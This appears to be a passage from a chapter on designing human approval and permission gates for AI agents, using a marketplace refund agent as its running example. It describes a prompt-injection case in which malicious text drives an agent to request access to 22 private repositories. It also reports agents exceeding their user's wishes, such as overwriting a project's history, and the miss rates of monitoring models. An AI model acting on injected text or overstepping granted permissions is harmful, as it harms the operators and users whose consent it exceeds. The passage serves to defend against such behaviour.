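Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. People, too, refuse harmless requests, and the participants with the fullest information refused about 14% of them.

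These volunteers caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests they saw were bad, so they had reason to read each one. An employee who sees one bad refund request in 50 will probably catch a smaller share than the table shows.

The confirmation message a person sees must match what the agent then does. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), software outside the agent writes this message, and each confirmation covers one action exactly as approved. If the agent changes the amount or recipient after approval, it needs a new confirmation.

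### Which actions deserve an approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules for actions the agent may never take, then rules for actions it may always take, and sends a person only what is left. To decide what to leave for a person, the operator can estimate whether a review is worth its cost:

> expected saving from a review = p × d × L

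Here p is the probability that the request is bad, d is the probability that the reviewer catches it, and L is the loss that a refusal prevents. Suppose 5% of refund requests are bad, an attentive employee catches half of those, and each review costs $2 in time and delay. Reviewing a $450 refund is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of $11.25, but reviewing a $60 refund prevents an average loss of only $1.50, which is less than the review costs.

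Adding small refunds to the queue can also make the review of large ones much less effective. If d falls to 5%, the rate Anthropic measured late in long sessions, reviewing a $450 refund saves only $1.13. Reviewing price changes would be even worse, because 500 a day at 33 seconds each would take an employee more than four and a half hours.

### People, second models and pre-approved ranges

A second model can review an agent's actions without getting tired. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code works in two stages, a quick check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reconsiders what the first flags. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of actions in which an agent had exceeded its user's wishes. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of the actions that exceeded the user's wishes. The 17% figure is imprecise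 because it is based on 52 real cases. In the misses, the reviewer usually identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly, such as by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

In the later study, auto mode judged the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. This is a strong case for using a model in place of people who approve commands out of habit, but a weaker case for using one in place of a careful specialist. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

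Designers also disagree about whether the second model should see the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that they can't sway the second model toward a bad decision, and found that including them, along with tool outputs, worsened its results on the real cases. *AgentBouncer* (2026) includes the explanation because an unusual request may make sense only in light of later steps. For refunds, the marketplace can avoid much of this problem by showing its own records to the second model.

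Pre-approved ranges let an agent act freely within set bounds. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and servers reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show how much harm the boundary prevented. The bounds also have to be set correctly, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what an agent may do.

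*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them outside the agent's task. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on a model, and the third set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of out-of-task actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model.

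Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions open. Of the 148 improper actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful here, so cutting prompts isn't enough by itself. The sessions were much shorter than the ones in which Anthropic saw attention decline.

The marketplace can pre-approve refunds of up to $200 and have a person decide on any larger ones. This limit is easy to state in dollars, and the few requests above it deserve careful review.

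### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation gives an agent extra authority for a stated reason and a short time. It suits needs that are legitimate but too rare to justify a permanent permission. Parkinson and colleagues include it in their elastic scheme, where more powerful temporary permissions expire sooner. In their sample settings, permission to read lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write at most 20.

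Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme that asks the owner when an agent needs more than its budget allows. In their example, malicious text makes an agent request access to one private code repository after another when it should be summarising public issues. The owner sees a single request for 22 repositories, which looks much stranger than 22 separate prompts. They want trusted software to write the explanation for the request from its own records, because an attacker may control the agent's explanation. They haven't yet tested whether owners make better decisions this way.

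The marketplace could add this rule:

```
RULE 6   request_larger_refund(order, amount, reason)
  allow if   order is the one this conversation concerns
        and  the buyer has reported a problem with it
        and  amount + earlier refunds on this order <= price paid
        and  no request for this order is waiting or refused
  show       price paid, earlier refunds, delivery record, photographs
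             the agent's reason, marked as unverified
  if approved
             raise RULE 2's $200 limit to the approved total
             for this order only, for one refund, for 30 minutes
  if nobody answers within 30 minutes
             alert a second employee
             tell the buyer when to expect a decision
```

The agent asks to refund $450 because of the broken frame. The employee sees that the buyer paid $450, that he has had no earlier refund and that the delivery company photographed the damage. She approves, and the agent calls the refund tool again. This refund raises the 24-hour total from $1,400 to $1,850. The gateway sends it, and the agent's extra authority then ends.

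The other limits still apply. If the day's refunds had already totaled $1,700, the gateway would have blocked this one because it would have brought the total to $2,150, over the daily limit, and the employee would have had to refund the buyer herself. Only an employee can reopen a refused request, so a persistent buyer can't get the agent to keep asking until somebody approves it.

An elevation can also cover several actions. Suppose the marketplace receives a notice in which the manufacturer admits that a batch of 12 sofas has weak frames. An employee could let the agent refund up to $450 on each of those orders until six o'clock, and raise the daily cap by $5,400 for those orders alone, instead of approving each refund separately. She makes one decision and the buyers get their money the same day. But if the notice is forged, that decision could cost the marketplace $5,400.

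Reviewing which permissions an agent borrowed and used shows whether its permanent limit is wrong. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the software should suggest making a permission permanent when an agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and suggest removing permissions that go unused. They add that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that granting it is safe.

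Suppose the agent asks employees to approve 60 refunds between $200 and $450 in a month, and they approve 57. Whether to raise the limit depends more on the three refusals than on the approval rate. If the refusals stopped false claims averaging $400, the reviews saved $1,200 and cost $120, so the limit should stay. If all three buyers were telling the truth, the reviews saved nothing that month and delayed 60 people's money. The operator also needs to check a sample of the 57 approvals, since an employee who approves by habit will have let some false claims through.
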